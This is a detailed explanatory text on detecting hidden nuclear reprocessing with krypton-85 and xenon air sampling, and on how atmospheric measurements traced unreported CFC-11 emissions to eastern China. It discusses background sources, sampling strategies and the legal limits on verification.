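Krypton from legal plants makes a hidden plant harder to find in two ways. Decades of releases have mixed through the whole atmosphere, so a weak plume has to rise measurably above that background. Fresh plumes from legal plants also drift across borders, and a sample of one looks the same as a sample from a hidden plant. Better instruments help with the first problem but not the second, where the reading is correct and only its explanation is wrong. Most traces have both problems to some degree. For example, old foam still leaks CFC-11, and many ordinary buildings resemble computing sites.

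### Splitting the background in two

To judge a krypton-85 reading, an analyst has to know how much of the gas the air there would contain without a hidden plant. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, estimated this background for the whole globe as a steady baseline plus daily variation.

The krypton-85 baseline, left over from 70 years of reprocessing, is roughly 1.3 to 1.5 Bq per cubic metre and has been treated as constant over a year at any given place. Rough arithmetic supports this assumption. The atmosphere contains about 5.5 million TBq of krypton-85, of which some 350,000 TBq decays each year. The ten reprocessing plants active in 2010 released about the same amount that year, so gains and losses nearly cancelled.

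The daily variation comes from recent plumes. The team had no record of when the ten plants released their krypton, so it used an estimated yearly total for each and assumed equal daily releases. La Hague accounted for 226,000 TBq, nearly two-thirds of the total, and Dimona for 576 TBq. The team then used a weather model to simulate how each day's release spread around the world over four weeks, and assumed that it had merged into the baseline after that. This produced a year of simulated readings at about 260,000 points on the globe.

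The logarithm of such readings follows a bell curve, because turbulence dilutes a plume by successive factors. On most days the air contains a little extra krypton, and on a few it contains a great deal. The analyst therefore sets the upper limit of normal by multiplying the typical value by a factor rather than adding a margin. If that factor is one multiplicative standard deviation, 84 per cent of readings with no covert source fall below the limit.

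The team counted a hidden plant as detectable where it raised the concentration 10 per cent above the baseline, about the same excess as the Tsukuba threshold. Known plants already cause variation that large over 60 million square kilometres, or 40 per cent of the Earth's land. If the team measured the variation at one standard deviation, as on its map, about one reading in six would exceed the threshold without any hidden plant even at the edge of this zone, and more would near the known plants.

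### How the background hides slow plants

Schoeppner and colleagues then added hypothetical hidden plants to the model. One in central France made no visible difference, because a plant that separates 8 kg a week releases about as much krypton in a week as La Hague released every five hours in 2010. One on the Great Plains of North America would probably also have stayed hidden, even with no legal plant nearby, because strong, steady winds diluted the plume. Only a plant in South America, where the background varies little, stood out. At 8 kg a week, its detectable plume covered 175,000 square kilometres.

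For samples taken at random places, p in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the plume's area divided by the area searched. If the search covers all the world's land, 1,000 samples have a 69 per cent chance of hitting the South American plant's plume. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser's slides of the same title (2015) also include a plant that separates 8 kg a month. Its plume covers only 25,000 square kilometres, so the same number of samples has a 15 per cent chance of hitting it.

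The plume shrinks faster than the release because its thin outer parts fall below the threshold first. Schoeppner later calculated average plume areas for three production rates, assuming the plant vents every day.

| Plutonium separated | Time to reach 8 kg | Detectable plume today, km² | Detectable plume after 30 years without releases, km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 g a day | 1 week | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
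| 270 g a day | 1 month | 23,000 | 275,000 |
| 22 g a day | 1 year | 850 | 18,000 |

The yearly plant releases at one-twelfth the rate of the monthly plant, and its plume covers one twenty-seventh of the area. With today's background, the extra days of searching do not make up for these reductions.

Schoeppner and Glaser, in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016), concluded that only plants separating one significant quantity a week or more have a chance of being detected at feasible cost. Judging by the plume areas, a verifier searching all the world's land would need about 280 samples a day for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the plume of the weekly plant in South America before it has its first 8 kg. The monthly plant would take 460 samples a day, and a plant that takes a year to separate that much would take 1,100. An atom trap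 can analyse six to eight samples a day, so finding even the weekly plant would take at least 35 traps. On these figures, finding a monthly plant costs less than twice as much as finding a weekly one, so the cut-off at one significant quantity a week depends on the budget, and a verifier with more money could set it lower.

### Searching a region with random samples

A search needs fewer samples when it covers only the countries that cause concern. In his study for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Schoeppner considered an area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China or the United States. He estimated that if a plant there separated 8 kg a month, about 50 random air samples a day would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting it before it finished the first 8 kg. If the plant took a year to separate 8 kg, 50 samples a day would give only an even chance of detecting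 it in that time, and a 90 per cent chance would take about 150 samples a day.

Dividing the areas in the table gives lower numbers, 33 samples a day for the monthly plant and 74 for the yearly one. The higher figures may allow for weeks when the weather makes the plume much smaller than average. All these figures assume a moderately variable background. Schoeppner considered the method virtually useless in Europe, where La Hague and Sellafield were both still running when he wrote.

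His worked example covers ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa that have or want nuclear programmes, with a total area of 9.8 million square kilometres. Aircraft or drones based at three airports would each collect about 17 samples a day. They would have to descend below 1 to 2 km for each sample, because a recent release seldom rises higher in detectable amounts. Analysing 50 samples a day would take seven to nine atom traps, or nine to 25 conventional counters. North Korea is much smaller, so two or three samples a day would be enough. One aircraft based in a neighbouring country could collect them if it had permission to fly over North Korea.

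Fixed stations would need to be close together, since krypton from a small plant becomes indistinguishable from the background within a few hundred kilometres. At a spacing of 300 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 110 stations. Schoeppner estimates that a station in the network that monitors for nuclear tests costs $1–2 million, plus $100,000–200,000 a year to run. At those prices, the krypton network would cost $110–220 million to build and $11–22 million a year to operate. He considers this prohibitive and calls random sampling "potentially" cheaper, but he does not estimate the cost of the flights, so the comparison is incomplete.

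The stronger argument for mobile sampling is that a violator cannot plan around it. An operator who knows where the stations are can check the weather forecast and vent when the wind will carry the plume between them, but this won't work if the verifier picks each day's sampling points at random that morning. Mobile sampling also suits reprocessing because the release goes on for weeks, so a search can miss the plume on most days and still succeed. A nuclear test may release its gas in one short puff, which only continuously running instruments will catch.

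A known site that is supposed to be closed needs no such search, only two or three fixed stations downwind, as at Dimona.

### What an end to civilian reprocessing would change

An analyst can subtract a constant baseline, but a high one still makes plumes harder to detect because the laboratory's error is about 3 per cent of whatever it measures. If all releases stopped, the baseline would fall to about 15 per cent of its present level in 30 years. An excess of 10 per cent would then be about 0.02 Bq per cubic metre instead of 0.14. The last column of the table shows how much larger the detectable plumes would become.

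Schoeppner estimated that ending all declared releases would cut the number of samples needed by about 20 per cent on average almost at once, because fresh plumes would disappear within days or weeks. The reduction would reach 60 per cent after ten years and 90 per cent after 30, which would lower the 50 samples a day in the Middle East example to about five.

Brander and colleagues found that the baseline over Germany and Switzerland has been roughly level since about 2005 and has declined slightly since 2017, in step with emissions from La Hague and Sellafield. Schoeppner warned that full-scale operation of Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant could offset the gain from closing Sellafield.

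Capturing krypton at the legal plants would reduce the background just as well, and Schoeppner and colleagues list it as an expensive option. But if every legal plant ran a capture system, a violator could copy a proven design instead of relying on a prototype.

### Wide-area sampling and the law

The IAEA's Board of Governors must still approve wide-area sampling under the Additional Protocol. Article 9 of the protocol, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also requires the agency to consult the state before asking for access. A state that cannot give access to the chosen locations must make every reasonable effort to offer alternatives.

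Cost has been the main obstacle. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, 2001) describes a feasibility study that the IAEA and several member states completed in 1999. The study looked for plants producing 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, in regions of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres. Air sampling had the best chance of detection per sample, but a network could be expensive even under the best conditions. The study generally assumed that no known nuclear plant was operating in or near the search area. Schoeppner and colleagues' map shows that this assumption fails over much of Europe and Asia, so the study probably understated the difficulty there.

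The IAEA does not appear to have gained permission for wide-area sampling since. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024), a July presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, still described Board approval as a condition to be met. It noted that most past assessments had found the method very costly, and proposed a laboratory in a lorry trailer that would collect and analyse samples on the road. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists 17 capabilities for which the safeguards department most needs outside support. The list includes more capacity to analyse environmental samples but not wide-area sampling.

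Approval would not permit wide-area sampling in every country. As of June 2025, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force (IAEA, 2025), so Article 9 does not apply to them. States may also attach conditions. The U.S. Code allows wide-area sampling on American territory only if it would help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons and would give no access to places of direct national security significance.

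### Xenon from bombs and from medicine

Radioactive xenon is the clearest case of a signal that can come from either a violation or an innocent source. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces it, and because it is a noble gas, it can seep out of the rock after an underground nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all such tests, opened for signature in 1996 but had not entered into force by July 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). The CTBTO, based in Vienna, already operates the treaty's monitoring network. The network's design includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 40 of which would also measure xenon.

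Xenon-133, the isotope monitoring stations detect most often, has a half-life of 5.2 days, so old releases decay within weeks and no worldwide baseline builds up as it does with krypton. The stations still detect civilian xenon every day from fresh releases, above all from a few plants that irradiate uranium to make molybdenum-99, the source of the most widely used isotope in medical scans. According to a 2017 poster from the CTBTO, a typical plant of this kind emits about as much radioactive xenon in a year as all the world's nuclear power stations combined. Auer, Hellman and Rizescu (2021), in *STAX Project*, put the major producers' combined emissions at about ten times the power stations' total and called these producers the network's main source of background.

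Ratios between isotopes help because they depend on how long the fission lasted. Stations measure four xenon isotopes, including xenon-133m (half-life 2.2 days) and xenon-131m (about 12 days). The m marks a nucleus in a long-lived excited state. Both form mainly from radioactive iodine. In a power reactor that runs for years, both build up to a ceiling at which they decay as fast as they form. In uranium irradiated for only six days, xenon-133m reaches about 76 per cent of its ceiling but xenon-131m only about 7 per cent, because its parent, iodine-131, has a half-life of eight days.

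On a scale where the reactor's ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m is 1, the six-day target's ratio is about 11. An explosion creates all its iodine at once, and the same simple calculation gives a ratio of about 31 after one day, 13 after three days and 2.6 after seven. A high ratio in a fresh release therefore makes a power reactor an unlikely source, but it does not rule out a medical plant, whose gas resembles that of an explosion slightly more than three days old. A second pair of isotopes helps because a single ratio cannot distinguish the effect of the gas's age from that of its origin.

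Measurements at the chimneys suggest that releases from medical plants resemble those from an explosion less than such calculations imply. Kalinowski (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, compared isotope ratios in the plants' releases with those expected after an explosion. Contrary to what simulations had predicted, the ratios differed whenever xenon-131m was present. This difference helps analysts only if they can measure xenon-131m, which a faint plume may not contain in detectable amounts.

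The other way to separate the sources is to estimate how much the civilian plants contributed. Under the STAX project, operators of medical isotope plants and power reactors voluntarily share measurements of the xenon leaving their chimneys, according to *Emissions from Nuclear Power Plants and Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (2023). An analyst uses a weather model to calculate the concentration these releases would cause at a station, then subtracts it from the reading to find how much xenon they don't explain.

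The timing of reported releases matters as much as the totals. In a second presentation, Kalinowski (2025) called the usual assumption of a constant release overly simplistic, because stations usually detect separate puffs. If a plant vents a week's xenon in one day, the true plume is seven times as strong as a model based on the weekly average predicts. Subtracting the prediction would leave six-sevenths of the legitimate plume, which would look like a release from an unknown source. Schoeppner and colleagues also assumed constant releases for krypton, so their map probably understates the peaks that legal reprocessing causes.

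Producers can also release less radioactive xenon. The CTBTO is working with the largest producers on a voluntary limit and helped install a chimney monitor at Indonesia's Serpong plant. Imaging Technology News reported that NorthStar, an American company, said its molybdenum-99 process emits no radioactive xenon. NorthStar was one of only six producers that had signed an emissions pledge at the time.

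### Remedies that carry over to other traces

A long record of measurements shows the normal range, including its rare peaks. In *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources*, Ross and Brander (2025) are using weather data from 2005 to 2024 to trace more than 10,000 weekly krypton samples back to their sources and see whether they can assign them to particular plants. However, if a hidden plant was already running steadily when measurements began, its releases are part of the normal range.

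Emission reports fill some of that gap. In the 1980s, American scientists estimated the Soviet Union's total plutonium production by subtracting the known American share from the krypton in the northern hemisphere. That worked because Soviet production was very large. Separating one bomb's worth of plutonium today would add less than 0.04 per cent to a year's worldwide krypton releases, so only plume-by-plume comparison can reveal it. Schoeppner and colleagues proposed that declared plants file their chimney data daily, and La Hague's operator has already given the German team detailed data for 2006 to 2013.

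Schoeppner later estimated that publishing release data would cut the number of samples needed by only about 10 per cent, even in regions with a high background. The data are more useful for explaining alarms. The verifier would need to check the reported releases, because a state with both a legal and a hidden plant could overstate the legal plant's releases to cover the hidden one's.

Isotope ratios can distinguish sources only when the process releases several measurable isotopes. Reprocessing does not release a useful set into the air, because krypton-85 is the only radioactive krypton isotope left in stored fuel in any quantity, and it is identical whether the plant is legal or not. Analysts therefore have to distinguish krypton sources by wind direction instead of the isotope ratios they use for xenon.

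Sampling upwind as well as downwind is especially useful because emissions from distant plants reach both samplers, and the difference between the readings is what the land in between has added. Each reading has its own error, so the error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large, and a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations rises from 0.14 to 0.20 Bq per cubic metre. However, most of the variation from legal plants cancels in the difference. Schoeppner classes a region as moderately variable if that variation has a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.5 Bq per cubic metre. At the top of that range, a single station would need a threshold of about 1.7 Bq per cubic metre, more than eight times that of the pair. The pair loses this advantage if a narrow plume from a legal plant crosses only one sampler, so the samplers have to be close enough together, and sample at matching times, for the same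 incoming air to pass both.

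## Tracing a banned gas back to its region: the CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is the clearest case of air measurements exposing production that a treaty had banned. Manufacturers once used the gas to blow insulating foam, fill aerosol cans and cool refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol ended production in developed countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses, so no large legal plants remained whose emissions could hide those of an illegal plant or be mistaken for them. The main legitimate source of emissions was the *bank*, the gas still held in old foam and equipment, which contained about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. A small share of the bank leaks out every year, so emissions from it should have fallen as it emptied.

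### A decline that slowed

Scientists at NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, collect pairs of air flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites, when the wind blows from a clean direction. Projections based on the shrinking bank of CFC-11 in existing products showed its concentration declining 1.5 to 2 times as fast after 2002. Instead, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, and by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

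Two other changes came at the same time. Nearly all CFC-11 emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more of the gas than the south. After 2012 that difference grew by half. The second change was at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where air from Asia arrives in autumn. Levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together in the autumn samples since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

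### The global mass balance

Global emissions follow from simple bookkeeping. Whatever enters the atmosphere either stays there or breaks down, so

E = ΔB/Δt + B/τ

E is emissions per year, B is the burden (the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere), ΔB/Δt is the change in burden per year, and τ is the lifetime, the burden divided by the mass destroyed each year. CFC-11 breaks down almost entirely in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it. Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of about 57.5 years.

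One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged roughly 247 ppt, a burden of 6.0 million tonnes, of which about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. The burden fell by only 2.1 ppt, or 51,000 tonnes, a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 53,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues obtained 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year using a model with separate boxes for the two hemispheres and the stratosphere.

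The same calculation for mid-2015 to mid-2017 gives about 74,000 tonnes. The team's average for 2014 to 2016 was 67,000 ± 3,000, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent. My simple estimate is higher partly because it covers slightly different years. Governments had been reporting near-zero production since 2006.

CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is the least certain number in the balance. Its accepted range is 43 to 67 years, which puts emissions in 2002–2012 anywhere between 39,000 and 89,000 tonnes a year. The later rise in emissions is much more certain, because an error in the lifetime affects both periods and mostly cancels. The burden shrank by about 365,000 tonnes between the two periods, so the yearly loss shrank by 8,500 tonnes if the lifetime is 43 years and by 5,400 if it is 67. This uncertainty shifts the estimated rise by only about 1,500 tonnes either way,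 which is the allowance the team made for it. Secret production that had stayed constant since the 1990s would have been much harder to notice.

Small calibration differences can distort emissions estimates. Every laboratory compares its air samples with reference gases of known concentration, and NOAA prepares its own by weighing. From 2008 to 2012, NOAA's older instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than those of AGAGE, the other global network. By the arithmetic above, that difference corresponds to nearly 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, more than a third of the rise that scientists later found. NOAA revised its scale in 2016, and the difference became negligible. Three NOAA measurement systems, one using a different type of detector with its own reference gases, all recorded the slowdown in CFC-11's decline.

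### From a polluted reading to a map of emissions

Scientists cannot identify the country responsible from a global emissions total. They also need stations close enough to the source to detect its plumes before they mix into the background air, and a way to trace those plumes back along the winds that carried them.

The key measurements came from stations at Gosan, on an island off South Korea, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Their instruments sample the air around the clock. Most of the time they record the clean-air level, but the readings climb when the wind comes off the Asian mainland. If a region emits 7,000 tonnes a year and a 5 m/s wind carries the gas away in a layer 1 km deep and 500 km wide, the outflow has about 15 ppt more CFC-11 than clean air, an excess of 6 or 7 per cent. Good laboratories can repeat a CFC-11 measurement to about 0.1 per cent, so the instruments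 could easily detect such a plume, but locating its source was harder.

A weather model can trace the air in a sample back to the places it passed over. *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, by Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, uses a model that releases 30,000 simulated particles at the station over the three hours around a sample and follows them back through 12 days of recorded winds. Every 15 minutes, the model records which particles are within 100 metres of the ground and which cell they are over, on a grid with cells roughly 25 km wide. Air picks up emissions only near the surface, so the time particles spend low over a cell measures how strongly emissions there could have affected the sample. The resulting map is called a footprint.

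One footprint shows only where the gas could have come from. Thousands of them, some from polluted air and some from clean, narrow down the possibilities. The analyst begins with a starting estimate of emissions in each cell, usually taken from inventories, and looks for the set of emissions that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ xⱼ)² / σᵢ² + Σⱼ (xⱼ − aⱼ)² / sⱼ²

Here yᵢ is how far the i-th reading exceeds the clean-air level, xⱼ is the unknown emissions from cell j, and Hᵢⱼ is the footprint, which converts emissions in the cell into extra gas at the station. The error σᵢ combines instrument and weather-model error. The starting estimate for the cell is aⱼ, with uncertainty sⱼ. The first term penalises emissions that fail to reproduce the readings, and the second penalises departures from the starting estimate.

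An example with one region shows how the two terms balance. Suppose the starting estimate is 7,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year and the readings alone imply 15,000 ± 3,000. The best fit is then 12,900 ± 2,600, close to the readings' value. If the station seldom receives air from the region, the readings might instead give 15,000 ± 20,000, and the best fit would be 7,500 ± 4,900, close to the starting estimate. An inversion gives a number for every cell on the map, including cells the stations provided no information about, so readers can identify those cells only from the uncertainties.

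Analysts also use the same weather model to interpret every reading. If the model consistently puts the mixed layer too low, its estimates for all the plumes will be off in the same direction, and collecting more readings will not correct the error.

### What the stations near China recorded

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues dealt with that danger in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) by running the analysis four times, combining two models of air movement with different statistical methods. Together, the four analyses put emissions from eastern China at 13,400 ± 1,700 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, 7,000 ± 3,000 more than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team found no significant rise elsewhere in eastern Asia, or in the other parts of the world where stations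 could have detected one.

The team estimated the global rise over the same years at 11,000 or 17,000 tonnes, depending on the method, so eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of it. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team called the region the primary cause of the increase. That is true only towards the upper end of the range.

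The regional rise of 7,000 ± 3,000 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in a hundred tries. The global rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 is 2.6 standard deviations from zero. Both fall below the threshold of 3.4 that Kemp and Schlosser recommended for a single krypton reading. Together they make a stronger case than either figure suggests, because an error in one estimate would not normally produce an error in the other. The global estimate depends on the lifetime of the gas and measurements of clean air, while the regional estimate depends on the wind and measurements of polluted air.

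Adcock and colleagues tested the result from a third place, with a different technique. Each spring from 2014 to 2018, when the wind usually carries mainland air towards Taiwan, they collected air samples on the island's coast, filling 135 steel canisters in all. CFC-11 averaged 3 per cent above the level at Mauna Loa and reached 272 ppt in the most polluted air. They divided the map into 15 regions, and only East China showed a clear relationship with CFC-11, with a correlation of 0.50, while no other region exceeded 0.3.

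They then estimated emissions without an inversion. If two gases come from the same area, their excesses rise and fall together, and the ratio of the excesses gives the ratio of the emissions:

E(CFC-11) = α × (M(CFC-11) / M(X)) × E(X)

X is a companion gas whose emissions other researchers have published, M is molecular weight, and α is the extra CFC-11 in a sample for each unit of extra X. With dichloromethane as the companion and an illustrative α of 0.026, the formula gives 19,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year if China emits 455,000 tonnes of dichloromethane. Another published estimate of 318,000 tonnes would give 13,000. Averaging over four companion gases, the team estimated CFC-11 emissions of 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, a rise of 7,000 ± 5,000 since 2008–2011.

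The agreement on 7,000 tonnes is less independent than it looks, because the Taiwan samples begin in 2014 and the team had to take the earlier level from previous studies. The samples do confirm that air from eastern China carried a lot of extra CFC-11 in the years they cover.

### Old foam, shifting air and by-products

The obvious innocent alternative to new illegal production was that old foam had begun to leak faster, perhaps because builders were demolishing the buildings that contained it. In 2008, emissions of 54,000 tonnes from a bank of 1.42 million tonnes meant a leak rate of roughly 3.8 per cent. By 2015, seven more years of leaks would have reduced the bank to about 1.04 million tonnes, so emissions of 67,000 tonnes would need a rate of roughly 6.4 per cent. Montzka and colleagues, working from a longer history, found that the rate would have had to double in about 15 years, which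 they thought improbable. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014.

Changes in atmospheric circulation were harder to rule out. CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratosphere, so if the circulation that lifts it there weakens for a few years, its concentration near the ground falls more slowly even with no new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this by running two climate models with the actual winds. The winds explained part of the slowdown, so the true rise in emissions could have been as little as half the estimated 13,000 tonnes. But they could not explain all of it, because with emissions held constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow as it did in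 the measurements. CFC-12 and CFC-113, which also break down in the stratosphere, showed no comparable change. This problem barely affects the regional result, because weaker circulation raises the background concentration everywhere but does not create plumes from Shandong.

Factories can also make CFC-11 unintentionally, as a by-product of making gases such as HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small and plants to capture most of them. This was a judgement about industrial practice, and it now looks weaker for other gases. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) points to increasing amounts of unreported CFCs, made as by-products or as raw materials for other chemicals.

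The chemistry of CFC-11 production offered a better test. Manufacturers start from carbon tetrachloride and usually make CFC-12 at the same time, and some of each escapes. Old foam does not release these two gases in the same pattern. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* had found signs of a new source of carbon tetrachloride in Shandong after 2012. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, reported that the region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013. Carbon tetrachloride also has legal uses as a raw material, so an excess of it alone is weak evidence. A simultaneous excess of all three gases in one region is much harder to explain without new CFC-11 production.

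### Foam makers and the Chinese government

The first evidence on the ground came before the regional calculation. In July 2018, two months after Montzka and colleagues published, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. According to CHEManager, a trade publication, research by the EIA and the *New York Times* also traced some of the emissions to a refrigerants plant in Shandong. Interviews cannot establish how many tonnes an industry uses, and a campaign group has an interest in finding a scandal, but the interviews identified specific users and a commercial purpose, which the air measurements did not.

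The likely motive was a shortage of HCFC-141b, the less harmful gas that foam makers had used to replace CFC-11 and that the protocol is also phasing out. Adcock and colleagues describe the suggestion, which they call speculative, that HCFC-141b became scarce just as demand for building insulation grew.

China denied being the main source of the rise and said it had made a major effort to close unauthorised plants. Its authorities also insisted that the emissions were too large to come from a single source. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that one factory was responsible. Making rigid foam immediately releases between about 4 per cent of the gas (for refrigerators) and 25 per cent (for sprayed insulation), and the rest stays in the foam. If foam making were the only leak, emitting an extra 7,000 tonnes a year would take 28,000 to 175,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Leaks at the chemical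 plants would lower those figures, but the total would still be a lot for one hidden plant. It would be less surprising from an industry with many small producers and users, which is what the EIA described. The objection doesn't undermine the atmospheric results, because Rigby and colleagues had attributed only about half of the global rise to eastern China.

### The fall after 2018

In February 2021 two papers reported that the extra emissions had largely stopped. The figures in the table come from the summary in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) and are in thousands of tonnes a year.

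| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

I think the fall in emissions is better evidence of illegal production than the rise was. A factory can stop production at once, but if foam had started leaking faster because of age or demolition, there is no reason the leaks would slow within two years.

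The fall in emissions is weaker evidence that publicity stopped the production. Park and colleagues found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11, and concluded that production declined during 2017 and 2018. The first paper appeared in May 2018, so some producers may have stopped before anyone accused them. Park and colleagues say only that timely reporting and action by industry and government in China were "perhaps" why the world avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

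The global emissions estimate for 2019 also shows the effect of atmospheric variability. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 1.0 per cent that year, the fastest decline since measurements began in the late 1970s. With that rate, the simple balance gives emissions of only about 41,000 tonnes, while NOAA estimates 52,000 tonnes after allowing for year-to-year changes in how quickly the gas breaks down. Anyone relying on the uncorrected figure would have thought that the rise in emissions from the violation had more than reversed.

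Some of the illegal gas is still trapped in foam. Park and colleagues estimated that this bank of CFC-11 in eastern China was 75,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000. The estimated increase worldwide is 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, a wide range because nobody knows how much gas leaked during manufacture. The foam will go on emitting CFC-11 for decades, and future analysts will have to count those emissions as background.

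CFC-11 emissions began to rise in about 2013, and the finding came out five years later. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, since NOAA expects the whole episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine from long-lived gases. The method would be too slow for a plutonium inspector, who may need an answer within weeks.

### The part that nobody could place

The stations narrowed the source to two provinces with a combined area close to that of Germany, but could not locate it much more precisely. Each footprint blurs as it is traced back over several days, and Adcock and colleagues found that factories, homes and farm fires in eastern China lie too close together for the samples to separate them. An inversion also locates emissions, and most CFC-11 probably escaped where workers blew or sprayed foam, which may be hundreds of kilometres from where the gas was made. The map of carbon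 tetrachloride is a better guide to production, but legal chemical plants appear on it too.

Rigby and colleagues could not trace about half of the global rise to a location, because few stations take frequent readings near other possible sources. In 2021, NOAA gave the same reason for not identifying the source regions behind the rest of the decline.

Much of this missing half may never have existed. By NOAA's figures, the world's emissions rose by 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes and eastern China's by 7,000 ± 4,000. If the errors are independent, the remainder is 6,000 ± 8,000 tonnes, a range that includes both zero and 14,000 tonnes, twice the Chinese increase. Without stations in the right places, investigators cannot distinguish a second violator from an error in the global sum. The unlocated part of the increase did shrink by 2019 along with the Chinese part, which would be a surprising coincidence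 if unconnected producers on another continent were responsible.

### Other gases and new stations

The same kind of gap between reported and measured emissions now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol and requires countries to report and reduce their emissions. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), of the World Meteorological Organization, write in *Expanding the Watch* that emissions should be between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes a year, based on known sources and reported destruction. Atmospheric measurements gave about 14,200 tonnes for 2023. Relative to what countries report, this gap is far larger than the one for CFC-11 ever was, and it has lasted for years.

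Detecting a mismatch between measured and reported HFC emissions has not settled who is responsible for it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists the mismatch among the more contentious issues at that year's meeting of the parties. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that it was still a concern when governments met again in Kigali in November 2026.

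Carbon tetrachloride is also still being emitted. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites inside the region and estimated emissions at 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year. The earlier study of eastern Asia had estimated 16,000 for 2009 to 2016, with a range of 9,000 to 24,000, so emissions have probably fallen. Because the sites were so close to the sources, the researchers could also name candidate industries, including general machinery and chemical manufacturing. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports the opposite trend for HCFC-141b. The rise began as illegal CFC-11 production was ending, which would fit foam makers returning to the permitted gas, although the timing alone does not prove it. Developing countries have until 2030 to phase out HCFC-141b.

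The parties have begun to fill the gaps in the network. *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, a July 2026 presentation from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, lists ten proposed locations that would extend coverage to most of the major unmonitored regions. The five priority locations are southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central or southern South America. Planners assume that a station can sample emissions from roughly 500 to 1,000 km around it. Before choosing a site, they simulate its readings with a weather model to see which areas it would cover in each season. A station in Viet Nam, for example, would receive air from different regions at different times of year. This helps to separate sources, but a few months of sampling can miss a whole region.

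In June 2026 the fund that helps developing countries comply with the protocol agreed to support pilot projects. Of the five countries approached, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the secretariat by July that they wanted to continue discussions, while India and Saudi Arabia had not. Hosting is voluntary, and a government that suspects its own industry has little reason to volunteer. But Gosan and Hateruma are both outside China, so a station in a willing neighbouring country downwind may be enough.

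Staff at a new site first fill flasks twice a week for about six months and send them to an established laboratory. If the location and the team prove suitable, sampling becomes more frequent, and a continuous instrument follows six to 24 months after collection begins. If a site filled its first flask in January 2027, its continuous record, like the one Gosan provided for CFC-11, would begin between mid-2027 and the start of 2029.

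## Particles and swipe samples at nuclear sites

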